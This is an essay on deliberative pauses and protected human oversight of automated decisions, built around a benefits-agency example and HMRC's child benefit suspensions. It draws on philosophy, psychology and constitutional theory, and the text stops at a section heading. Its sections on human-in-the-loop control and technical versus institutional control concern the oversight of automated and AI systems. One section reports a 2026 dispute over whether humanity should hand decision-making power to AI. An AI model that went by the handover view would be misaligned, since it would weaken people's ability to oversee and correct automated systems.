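# Deliberative pauses and protected human oversight in fast automated decision-making

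## What a deliberative pause is and what it is meant to fix

A deliberative pause is a planned interval between a machine's output and its effect, which an organisation or a law reserves for examining the decision and, where necessary, stopping it. It is a response to the speed of software that now makes decisions officials, bank clerks and editors used to make by reading a file. A program can cut off a benefit, block a payment or hide a post before anyone has looked at the case. A decision also counts as automated if a person approves the machine's output without examining it, because the approval adds no further assessment of the case. Protected oversight, a related idea, is human review that people who want a faster decision cannot deprive of time, information, authority or independence.

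### A benefits agency with 10,000 flags a month

Imagine a benefits agency that compares its payment list with another department's records. When the two disagree, for example about a claimant's address, software flags the payment for suspension. It flags 10,000 payments a month, and every suspension takes effect immediately. A claimant who has done nothing wrong finds out when the money doesn't arrive, and then has to prove the records are mistaken.

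Now the agency changes one rule, so that each suspension waits five days and takes effect only if a caseworker confirms it. The software, the data and the number of flags stay the same. The agency keeps paying during the wait, so it bears the cost of uncertainty instead of the claimant, and it will pay some people who are no longer entitled to the money. The caseworker also reviews each case before payments stop, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

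Something close to the version without a pause happened in Britain. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examines how HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, checked child benefit claims, which it also pays. HMRC used Home Office air-travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. By April 2026 it had found 38% of the claims ineligible. In 59% of cases it had either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the enquiry after checking payroll records. Some of these people had booked a flight and never taken it. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border, so the flight data did not show their return.

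A five-day pause might have caught the roughly 22% of cases that were dropped after a check of HMRC's own payroll records, since that check needs no letter or reply. In another 37%, the claimant had to establish eligibility with documents or, later on, by telephone. If the invented agency's flags were of the same quality, a five-day hold with a records check would spare some 2,200 claimants a month, but would do little for another 3,700 unless the caseworker phoned them. (Both figures may be somewhat generous to claimants, since HMRC's late payroll check favoured them and the telephone route probably lowered the standard of proof.) Post would be too slow. In The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, a respondent objects that even the month HMRC now allows is tight, because its letters can take weeks to arrive. A pause of a few days would therefore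 mostly give the agency time to check its own records, with little opportunity to hear from the claimant.

### The five parts

Any pause has a trigger, a hold, a review, a decision and a default that applies if no one responds. The table shows all five for the invented agency and for the scheme HMRC restarted in March 2026, which the National Audit Office also describes.

| Part | Invented agency | HMRC from March 2026 |
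|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the condition, fixed in advance, that starts the pause | Any suspension that the data match produces | A travel-data match that survives checks of payroll and other records |
| Hold: the decision exists but has no effect | Five days, with payment continuing | A month or more, with payment continuing |
| Review: someone examines the case | A caseworker compares the flag with the rest of the file | Staff assess the evidence that the claimant sends |
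| Decision: the review ends in an answer | Confirm or cancel the suspension | Continue payment, ask for more evidence, or end entitlement |
| Default on silence: what happens if no answer comes | The caseworker has not confirmed, so the suspension lapses | The claimant has not replied, so HMRC suspends payment, and ends entitlement after a further month without a reply |

The trigger determines how much of an organisation's work the pause affects. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends oversight in proportion to risk, with formal and fail-safe processes for decisions that threaten people's rights and lighter ones for other decisions. An agency following that advice might pause before every suspension but correct misspelt names without delay.

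The definition of a hold needs to specify what is being held, because officials could describe either of HMRC's two arrangements as a pause. In its first rollout, HMRC suspended payments during the enquiry. Since March 2026, it has continued payments while it enquires, so the data match has no effect until someone has examined it. HMRC had a reason for the earlier approach, since 61% of the enquiries it opened in its 2024 pilot ended in a finding of ineligibility, and an immediate suspension stops those losses on the first day.

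The default determines what happens when the reviewer does not respond. In the invented agency, a suspension lapses unless a reviewer confirms it, so an overloaded office errs towards paying. If unreviewed suspensions took effect on the sixth day instead, an overloaded office would make the same errors as before, five days later. HMRC's rule, by contrast, applies when the claimant does not respond, so a family that never received the letter looks the same as one that has emigrated.

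### Appeals, bans and slow machines

An appeal starts after the decision has taken effect. HMRC had finished its enquiries for 76% of the eligible claims by mid-November 2025 and for 93% by the end of December. It backdated the payments it reinstated, but households had already gone without them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the roles people play around AI systems, offers a test for telling a pause from later correction. The test is whether a person can step in before the particular output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. A weekly batch review passes if the agency releases its decisions only afterwards, while a weekly audit of decisions already in force can improve only the next batch.

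A ban on the data match would have protected every wrongly flagged family in the HMRC case, but it would also have allowed the 9,010 claims that HMRC found ineligible to continue. With a pause, HMRC could still use the match to find such claims.

The agency whose computer needs five days to process its flags delays suspensions exactly as long as the agency with the caseworker, but nobody reads the flags during that time. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, proposes judging a slowdown by how much it delays the work, how much human attention it requires and what opportunities for oversight it creates. It adds that people must have enough information and be able to act on it at that moment. By these criteria, the slow computer adds delay without creating any opportunity for oversight.

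### What speed changes

The case for pausing depends on the claim that speed changes a decision itself as well as its timing. In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2022) develops this claim for automated decisions. He starts from the premise that judgement takes time, which has a history in philosophy. He also draws on sociologists who describe a whole society accelerating, but he focuses on particular kinds of decision and distinguishes four dimensions of their speed.

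Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgement. Susser imagines a tweet threatening to kill its recipient. Later posts might reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party, but a filter that ruled within a second could not have taken them into account. Timing is when a system steps in. Fraud software at a bank halts a suspicious payment immediately, where slower methods would leave someone to trace it afterwards. Frequency is how often the system judges. Susser notes that credit scores once changed about monthly, whereas bureaus now adjust them constantly, which leaves borrowers less room to make up for a mistake. Lived time is how the person affected experiences the process. People find it creepy when an advert appears moments after they have talked about the product, although there is little evidence that their phones are listening. A decision that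 arrives too fast also gives people no time to understand or contest it.

A five-day hold affects only some of these dimensions. It lengthens the duration of the agency's judgement and changes the timing of its intervention, but it does not change the frequency, because the data match still runs over everyone as often as before. Its effect on lived time depends on whether the agency tells the claimant about the hold. If it does not, the claimant discovers the suspension at the cash machine and experiences it just as they would an instant one, even though a caseworker considered it for five days before confirming it.

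Susser also describes four effects that a change of speed can have on the values at stake:

- Disruption replaces existing norms about pace, such as the expectation that criminal trials move quickly and legislation slowly.
- Re-calibration shifts the weight between competing values, as when Indiana automated its welfare enrolment and made call-centre response time a key measure of performance, but not accuracy.
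- Displacement moves a cost out of sight: social media companies saved labour by automating moderation, then had to build slow appeal systems to deal with the errors.
- Temporal fairness concerns who gets the fast treatment and who gets the slow, and here Susser's example is practically a deliberative pause for the famous, since Facebook's XCheck programme kept flagged posts by politicians and celebrities online while better-trained staff reviewed them.

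He objects to the assumption that speed is neutral or automatically good, but he says explicitly that speed is not bad in itself. A defendant in custody gains from an earlier verdict, and software that helps lawyers sift documents faster may be a plain improvement. On this view, slowness is not good in itself either. If the agency applied its five-day hold to first payments as well as suspensions, new claimants would have to wait for money they were due, and that pause would need its own justification.

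### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate, because nothing passes without approval, and the watcher to a switch, because the process runs until the watcher stops it. They place the boundary between levels five and six of an older scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux see this single step on the scale as a change in the kind of role the human has.

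What happens when the reviewer doesn't respond also separates being in the loop from being on the loop. The agency's caseworker is in the loop as long as a suspension lapses unless the caseworker confirms it. If unconfirmed suspensions took effect instead, the caseworker would be on the loop, even with the same files and five days.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person can alter. They call it "trivial monitoring" when the person can only accept the machine's answer or halt it. A person who picks from several options has more influence, and one who works back and forth with the machine has more still. By this measure, a caseworker who may only confirm or cancel holds a weak position, whether her silence counts as confirming or cancelling. The agency would do better to let her ask for evidence or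 reduce a payment in part. Chiodo and colleagues grant that halting a process can be a crucial safety role, but they expect its passivity to expose people to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to intervene.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and not look for evidence against it. In the studies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws together, people either miss a problem because the system did not flag it or follow the system's advice when the advice is wrong. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors with older automation, and there is evidence of the bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result. The caseworker's main danger is following bad advice, since she never sees the files that the match failed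 to flag.

This is why the presence of a human is weak evidence of oversight. A person who clicks "approve" on everything meets the definition of being in the loop but, as Baum and Laux argue, oversees nothing. Someone on the loop who is ready and able to intervene may protect people better. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making and that each suspension relied on a manual step by staff. More than half of those suspensions still affected people whom HMRC later cleared.

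### Being able to stop, and being in a position to

A reviewer who spots the error may still be unable to do anything about it. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about the companies building the most advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. They do not count the ability to warn, audit or recommend as control. In the benefits agency, a cancel button provides technical control. Institutional control requires a caseworker who can see the whole file, has time to read it, may press the button without asking the manager whose savings target would be affected, and will not be penalised for pressing it.

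Technical control can be worth nothing to a human overseer who lacks the information and time to use it. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel could brake or steer at any moment. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her, and she was looking down, allegedly at her phone. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for most of that time, and gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is roughly human reaction time. The employee had the authority and the means to stop the car but lacked the information and time, partly because she was not paying attention and partly because the system's design produced a warning too late for her to act on.

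At HMRC the loss of review was slower and easier to trace. During the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before any payment stopped, which removed 12% of the matches. In May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff dropped the check. The experienced staff were not going to be available in time, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. According to the National Audit Office, no governance body was responsible for approving the move to a full rollout, and no single senior official was in charge of the scheme. The check was useful and came before the decision took effect, but it was unprotected because the people running the operation could remove it when it became inconvenient.

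HMRC was also slow to stop. It recognised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it opened another 9,839 enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October and did not stop opening new ones until the end of the month. Nothing technical prevented it from stopping earlier. HMRC was counting ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no direct measure of how the scheme affected people entitled to the money. It learned of the trouble from their telephone calls and from members of Parliament.

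## Why judgement is said to need time

Susser's premise that judgement takes time is old, but philosophers have held different versions of it. Aristotle described an inquiry that lasts until the inquirer finds a way to act. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, described what people do when something stops them from acting out of habit. Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt asked how people can get beyond their own point of view when they judge. An agency that holds its decisions for five days could appeal to any of these accounts, but each would justify a rather different use of that time.

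### Deliberation as inquiry

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate about things that they can bring about themselves and whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet, and people deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because they have worked out the rules of navigation less exactly. They deliberate about means and take the end for granted. A doctor assumes that he should heal the patient and works backwards from the cure until he reaches a step he can take now, which Aristotle compares to analysing a geometrical construction. If a route requires something impossible, such as money that nobody can raise, the doctor abandons it.

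On this account, people do not deliberate about particular facts. They perceive whether the thing on the table is bread. Similarly, officials in the benefits agency find out whether a claimant has moved abroad, but they deliberate about what to do with the payment in the meantime. Officials who ask for time to deliberate may instead need time to look something up, which could take four minutes or four weeks.

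Aristotle's remark about pace comes later, where he distinguishes good deliberation from skill in guessing, which is quick and involves no reasoning. People deliberate for a long time, he observes, and they say that one should carry out the conclusions quickly "but should deliberate slowly". He is reporting a saying, and his argument depends little on it. A few lines later he points out that one man may reach a good result after long deliberation while another reaches it quickly, and he denies that the slower man has deliberated well just because he took longer. Good deliberation gets the end, the manner and the time right, so taking too long can be a fault. It is also a fault to reach the right action through a false step in reasoning. A caseworker who cancels a mistaken suspension because she misread a date has helped the claimant, but she has not deliberated well.

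### Stopping a habit

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, first published in 1922, Dewey explains why people start deliberating. In his account, they act from habit until a habit conflicts with a new impulse and the conflict blocks action. They then imagine each possible course of action in turn, to see where it leads and what gets in its way, and choose when one course looks clear. Dewey calls this process a "dramatic rehearsal", and he offers it in place of the utilitarian view that people deliberate by adding up expected pleasures and pains.

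Rehearsing an act in imagination lets people change their minds before it has consequences they cannot undo. A hold gives an organisation a similar chance to cancel a suspension before any family loses money.

Dewey says that deliberation is slow: "It takes time to put objects in order." But he adds that stopping a habit takes force, which comes from another habit. A five-day delay in the payment system therefore does not by itself interrupt a caseworker who approves flags by habit, because she feels no competing impulse. She needs a reason to doubt the flag, such as a recent payslip from a British employer or a colleague who thinks the flag is wrong. More reflection is not always better, either. Dewey lists vices of reflection beside those of impulse, including the fear of taking responsibility for a decisive choice, and a hold lets a nervous official put off that choice.

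### Judging from where others stand

In the *Critique of Judgement*, as part of an argument about taste, Kant gives three maxims for ordinary understanding: think for yourself, think from the standpoint of everyone else, and think consistently. Kant says that someone who follows the second maxim has an enlarged mind, whatever their natural gifts. They set aside the private circumstances that colour their judgement and look at it as others might. They compare it with the possible judgements of other people more than the actual ones, so they can do this alone.

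Arendt, the German-born political theorist who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961, extended this idea to politics and morals. *Ethics for Dark Times* (MacLeod, 2010) points out that Kant did not think the kind of judgement he found in taste had any bearing on morality. In *Truth and Politics*, Arendt describes forming an opinion by bringing to mind the standpoints of people who are absent. *Representation in Absentia* (Champlin, 2011) quotes her summary, "Political thought is representative." She held that the more of these standpoints a person has in mind, the more valid the conclusion. A caseworker using this approach would consider how the flag looks to a parent who booked a flight and then stayed at home with a sick child.

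*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article that sets algorithmic decisions against Arendt's political thought, mentions a reading of her late work on which spectators judge better than actors. People in the heat of the moment may lose the detachment they need to imagine how others see things. The article doesn't treat the two roles as fixed, since someone who acts by day can think about it at night. This gives some reason to sleep on a decision, at least when the decider is caught up in it. The argument probably doesn't apply to routine cases, such as a clerk's two-hundredth address mismatch of the week.

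Arendt's better-known idea is that thinking is itself a kind of stoppage. In her essay *Thinking and Moral Considerations*, she writes that thinking "interrupts all doing" and that doing interrupts thinking. Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, knew what he was doing, but he had struck her as a man without grand motives who did not think about it. Comment's *Thoughtlessness, Sloth and the Call to Think* stresses that he knew, and concludes that new facts or better information cannot cure thoughtlessness of his kind. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking Is Out of Order* (2021), when an emergency carries everyone else along, people who stop to think become conspicuous, and their refusal to join in becomes "a kind of action".

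Advocates of deliberative pauses should be careful how much they borrow from Arendt, because she uses "thinking" to mean reflection that serves no practical purpose and leaves no settled result. She compares it to the veil that Penelope unpicked and began again. A caseworker who compares a flag with payroll records is doing something more useful and more ordinary. *Arendt on Judgment and Social Media* (Berkowitz, 2020) adds that people think in solitude but build a common world only by judging, when they try to win others over to an opinion.

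It is also uncertain how much good thinking does. In *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, Formosa reads Arendt as claiming only that it makes a person less likely to do or support evil. The philosopher Joseph Beatty, as MacLeod reports, objects more sharply that if thinking yields no positive results, as Arendt insists, it has no necessary connection with respect for other people. MacLeod agrees that Arendt's essay is unpersuasive by itself, and adds the argument that critical thinking makes people impartial, which makes sound judgement possible. Arendt died before she wrote the part of *The Life of the Mind* on judgement, so nobody knows whether she would have accepted this addition.

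### Four arguments for delay

These accounts and the HMRC case give four arguments for delay: missing facts arrive, the decider considers other standpoints, the decider comes to reasons they can answer for, and the delay breaks a routine. Some of these arguments depend on clock time, meaning hours or days that must pass whatever anyone does. Others depend on a second person, or just on a step in a procedure.

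Missing facts are the strongest reason to delay a decision. Some facts do not exist yet when the machine produces its output, like the later posts in Susser's example of the threatening tweet. Others exist but have not reached the agency, like those in a claimant's letter, and no internal procedure can make them arrive sooner. HMRC's payroll check shows the limit of this argument, since it required an extra step but no waiting. An agency that relies on the argument should be able to name the fact it is waiting for and estimate when it will arrive, because otherwise it has no basis for choosing a particular delay, such as five days.

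On Kant's version, considering other standpoints needs only a procedure. A form could ask the reviewer to describe how an honest claimant might have produced the same record. The trouble is that people imagine with what they already know. An official who has never lived near the Irish border may not think of the family that flies out of Belfast and comes home through Dublin, while somebody from Newry would mention it immediately. Aristotle recommends calling in others on important questions because we distrust our own ability to decide them. That is an argument for a second person, and the clock time it justifies is however long it takes to reach them. (Part of the case for delay in legislatures is similar.)

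Kant's first maxim requires people to come to their own reasons, since a person who passively adopts a conclusion has not thought for themselves. This requirement also fits Aristotle's complaint about false steps. To form her own reasons, the caseworker needs perhaps twenty minutes with the file. The rest of the five days, while the file sits in a queue, contributes nothing. She needs another person only as someone to answer to, and it may help if the procedure makes her write down her reasons before she sees the machine's.

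An agency needs an interruption to break a routine, but the length of the interruption hardly matters. A hold that applies identically to every case soon becomes a routine too. Thirty seconds of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers record their own view before they see the system's output, might do more than a week's delay. Researchers have tested such steps in experiments with people who use AI. If Dewey is right, the step will work only when it gives the reviewer a real alternative to consider.

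Much of the philosophical case for delay therefore supports giving reviewers more working hours. Adding calendar days is easier to defend when it takes days to obtain a fact or reach a person. An agency that announces a long hold without hiring anyone adds only calendar days, which help less than reviewers' hours.

### When the first answer is already right

Psychological research also challenges the idea that slow judgement is better judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their disagreement about intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts who decide well under pressure. The fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of one plausible action and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it would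 not, they changed it or moved to another. This is the rehearsal Dewey described, done quickly and usually with only one course of action.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition of this sort deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain stable links between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some spot an infection before it shows up in a blood test, but people who make long-range political forecasts do not meet them. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

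By this standard, delaying an experienced fire commander's decision would be foolish and dangerous. The benefits caseworker has less reason to trust her judgement. When she wrongly confirms a suspension, the mistake may take months to emerge and may be reported to another team. She could handle thousands of cases this way and gain more confidence than skill, so her feeling of certainty is no reason to let her skip the review.

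In *Fast Logic?* (2017), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys raised another difficulty by testing the popular account of reasoning in which a quick, intuitive system makes mistakes and a slow one corrects them. They asked people to answer reasoning problems twice. The first time, participants had a tight deadline and a memory task to limit deliberation. The second time, they could take as long as they liked. Participants often answered correctly in the rushed round, and those who did were confident in their answers. In later work on the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, Bago and De Neys found that many people who ended with the right answer had begun with it. They suggested that these people use deliberation to verify an insight they already have.

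That is real evidence against the assumption that extra thinking time will turn wrong answers into right ones. It is less relevant to holds, because the problem gives participants everything they need, whereas during a hold a missing fact can arrive or a claimant can telephone. The result bears mainly on the argument about reasons of one's own, which it partly weakens and partly supports. Even if people often deliberate to check an answer they already have, an official who must explain a decision to the person it hurts can still use the time.

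### When reflection only defends the first answer

A more damaging possibility is that reflection changes only how well people defend themselves. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then reason like a lawyer building a case for a client. His leading example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and without harm to either. Most people condemn it immediately and then look for a reason. They mention birth defects or emotional damage, and when an interviewer reminds them that the story excludes both, many keep their judgement and admit that they cannot explain it.

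In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that such behaviour arises because reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. This would explain why individuals are good at finding support for what they already believe but lazy about looking for objections, and why they do better when they argue with people who disagree. On one standard logic puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, about one person in ten succeeds alone, while most groups succeed after discussion.

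Dewey called deliberation irrational when a person is so fixed on an end that they foresee only the consequences that help them reach it. A manager with a savings target who gets five days to reconsider a suspension may well spend them finding more reasons for it.

The evidence on rationalisation counts heavily against pauses in which the same person looks at the same file for longer. It doesn't affect the missing-facts argument, because a missing payslip supplies the same information whoever reads it. It strengthens the argument for a second person, provided that this person doesn't share the first one's stake in the answer. It weakens the case for Kant's solitary method most, because a reviewer who consults only the objections she can imagine is relying on the search that Mercier and Sperber think people do badly. Haidt also allows that other people can change a judgement by prompting a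 new intuition, and he thinks this happens more often than a change of mind through private reflection.

### If the machine can deliberate

A machine might deliberate well in seconds. If it worked back from a goal to an available step, simulated a thousand courses of action, made the claimant's case as thoroughly as the agency's, and wrote out its reasons, it would have done most of what the philosophers described before a caseworker could open the file. Aristotle would object that choice combines reasoning with desire and requires a moral character. That is a reason not to call the machine's output a "choice", but a claimant whose payment is rightly left alone may not care what the output is called.

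Of the four arguments, the argument that facts may be missing holds up best, but it does not require a human, since a machine can also wait for a letter to arrive. The other three are much weaker once the machine considers standpoints and gives reasons better than the reviewer does. A reviewer may even make things worse by overruling correct decisions and keeping people waiting.

One answer is to doubt that the machine deliberates well. HMRC's data match, for example, was wrong more often than it was right. It takes time to establish that a system deliberates well, and this has to be done before anyone relies on it. But an organisation can do it by testing the system and following up a sample of its decisions. If the results are good, they give no reason to hold each later decision for a person to review. Anyone who still wants that review has to argue from something other than accuracy,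 usually answerability or legitimacy.

### Someone to answer for it

A person injured by a decision is owed an explanation from someone who can put things right and take the blame. Pope Leo XIV (2026) defended a version of this idea in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican on 30 October. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. He said that certain decisions must never be delegated, thinking of people on lists of suspects or in border-control databases, who risk becoming mere data. He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He pointed to the Holy See's *Magnifica humanitas*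 (2026), the encyclical on AI he had issued in May, and encouraged states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The Pope's two formulas differ in strength. If nobody may delegate a decision, a person has to make it, but if the decision need only remain under human control, a machine could make it while someone on the loop is ready to intervene and informed enough to do so effectively. His list is also short. The families whose travel records HMRC consulted might recognise his worry about border databases, but a child benefit payment is not a matter of life, freedom or force.

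The Pope called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent problem, since many of the ethical principles are already known. The Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his call for independent oversight, so that decisions about AI "can be examined, challenged when necessary" and any harm remedied. An institution could do all of this after a decision has taken effect.

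Answerability requires a responsible person with real power, but that person generally need not examine each case beforehand. A minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw, and people don't usually think this improper if she can find out what happened, correct it and lose her job over it. Prior examination is required only when later correction would come too late, as with a shooting or a deportation into danger, or when the affected person is entitled to a decider's own reasons. Answerability doesn't justify making a reviewer with ninety seconds per file take the blame for whatever the machine produced, since she can't explain the decision any better than the claimant can.

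### Who is entitled to decide

Legitimacy concerns the right to decide, and making a better decision does not give someone that right. A benevolent stranger who managed your money well without your consent would still have taken it. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* raises a related concern about algorithms, one that would remain even if bias, discrimination and unfairness had been dealt with. The concern is that people will lose occasions to meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide something together, because a democracy depends on citizens having that experience.

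This argument is persuasive for decisions about rules. Citizens and their representatives have a claim to decide whether to match travel data against benefit claims at all, and whether to stop the money before or after the enquiry. The argument is much less persuasive for a single suspension. An assembly of equals would not have discussed one family's trip to Spain, and a legislature that has openly authorised a machine to apply its rule has arguably already made the suspension legitimate, provided that it can withdraw the authority. At HMRC, the workshop decision to drop the payroll check was a better candidate for a pause on these grounds, since it changed how thousands of people were treated.

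The leaders of the large AI companies argued publicly about legitimacy in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The report also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

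Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his own earlier remarks.

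The executives sell the systems in question, so their statements are evidence of what they think it wise to say in public. None of them defended a handover. More usefully, Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. He would let AI do the second and would not regard that as surrendering anything. Many automated decisions are hard to classify this way. Software that compares two addresses is completing a task, but when the result stops a family's income, the state has used its power over them.

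## Speed and the balance of political power

In most democracies, parliament sets the conditions under which an agency may stop a family's income, the executive applies them, and courts settle disputes about them. These branches work at different speeds, and several political theorists argue that when society accelerates, the fastest branch gains power at the expense of the others.

### Three kinds of acceleration

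The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa complains that writers on speed usually treat all acceleration as one kind. His *What Is Social Acceleration?* distinguishes three. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding-up of a process that has a goal, such as transport or production. Rosa includes faster administration, so a data match counts as technical acceleration. The acceleration of social change means that experience goes out of date sooner, as people change jobs, partners and party loyalties more often, though Rosa admits that sociologists have no agreed way to measure this. The pace of life rises when people fit more into a day by hurrying, skipping rests or doing several things at once.

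Rosa points out that faster machines should slow the pace of life, because each task takes less time. Time becomes scarce only when the amount of work grows faster than the speed of doing it, as when people travel three times as far at twice the speed. Software that compares records in a second would free up officials' time if the number of comparisons stayed the same, but officials run it on everyone, and each match then requires letters and decisions that take as long as before.

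The French theorist Paul Virilio argued that speed is itself a form of power. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019) open *Virilio's Parting Song* with his line "There is no democracy, only dromocracy". Dromocracy means rule by speed, from the Greek for a race. Douglas, in *The Calm Before the Storm*, quotes Virilio's claim that "moving-power" replaces power based on knowledge, so that moving first matters more than knowing most. His best examples come from war. Cities used to slow invading armies, but *Virilio, War, and Technology* explains that aircraft, submarines and missiles can now strike them instantly from hidden positions. A parliament cannot debate its reply to a missile that lands in half an hour. Decisions about child benefit have no such deadline, and Virilio's slogan is too broad to distinguish the two cases.

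### Slow legislatures, quick executives

In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the American political theorist William Scheuerman uses Rosa's three kinds of acceleration to examine how speed affects a constitution. He finds that the founders of liberal democracy gave each branch of government its own pace. In Federalist 70, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Alexander Hamilton wanted one man at the head of the executive for the sake of "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", but he thought that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". A legislature has to hear many views and interests, which takes time in any group larger than a committee, and a second chamber slows it further. The summary of his later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, includes courts as well as legislatures among the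 bodies meant to be deliberate.

If the executive is the branch best equipped to act quickly, and a faster society needs more quick action, a growing share of decisions will seem to belong with the executive. Emergencies strengthen this effect, so a president who wants more power benefits from exaggerating or even manufacturing them. During the New Deal, supporters of presidential authority over trade argued that America's rivals had chief executives who could act promptly. Public impatience also favors the executive. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* suggests that once people prize speed above all, they begin to see parliamentary scrutiny and judicial review as obstacles.

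Scheuerman (2024) argues in *Time and the Separation of Powers* that acceleration upsets the "clockwork" of divided government, but he says that only systematic empirical research could establish whether it has contributed to the growth of executive power. In his account, judges have gained power too. Thirteen of the ninety-nine state legislative chambers can block an amendment to the American constitution, so judges have adapted it through interpretation, which is slow but usually quicker than amendment. He also doubts Hamilton's contrast between a fast executive and a slow legislature. A modern executive is a collection of competing departments that can take a long time over simple things, while legislators no longer travel by horse or wait weeks for news.

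Automation weakens his reassurance about sluggish departments. In 2002 an executive that wanted to stop 20,000 payments needed enough officials to work through 20,000 files, and their slowness gave everyone else time to notice. Software removes much of that delay. Parliaments and courts have not sped up comparably, because their work is largely listening to people.

### When the software acts first

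HMRC's child benefit scheme fits the pattern fairly well. The House of Commons was in recess for more than half of the first rollout, from August to October 2025. Individual MPs still passed on complaints, but a parliamentary inquiry takes months, and a court can rule only if a claimant has the advice and stamina to bring a case. In Australia, the automated Robodebt scheme began calculating welfare debts in 2015 by averaging people's annual income across the year. The government did not concede in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid until November 2019.

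Legislators have long known that agencies can present them with decisions that are already made and hard to reverse, and slow procedure is one of their defences. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) cites an argument by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that delay is deliberately built into the regulatory process, partly because legislators want it. An American agency must usually publish a proposal and invite comments before making a rule, which gives opponents time to reach their representatives. An agency that changes a setting in its software may affect as many people without making anything the law counts as a rule. HMRC, for example, dropped its payroll check in a workshop, and nobody outside had a chance to object.

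Whoever acts first also sets the position that everyone else must work to change. Friedman, in *The Exploitation of Legal Delay*, describes how a legislature can profit from this. It passes a law that it expects the Supreme Court to reject, enforces it while the case climbs through the courts, and after losing passes another that does the same thing slightly differently. An agency can benefit in the same way without planning to. While the judges deliberate, the suspension stands, and their slowness protects whatever the agency did last. A hold reverses this, because payment continues during the argument. (Suspensive effect does something similar for individual legal challenges.)

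### Delay as a constitutional tool

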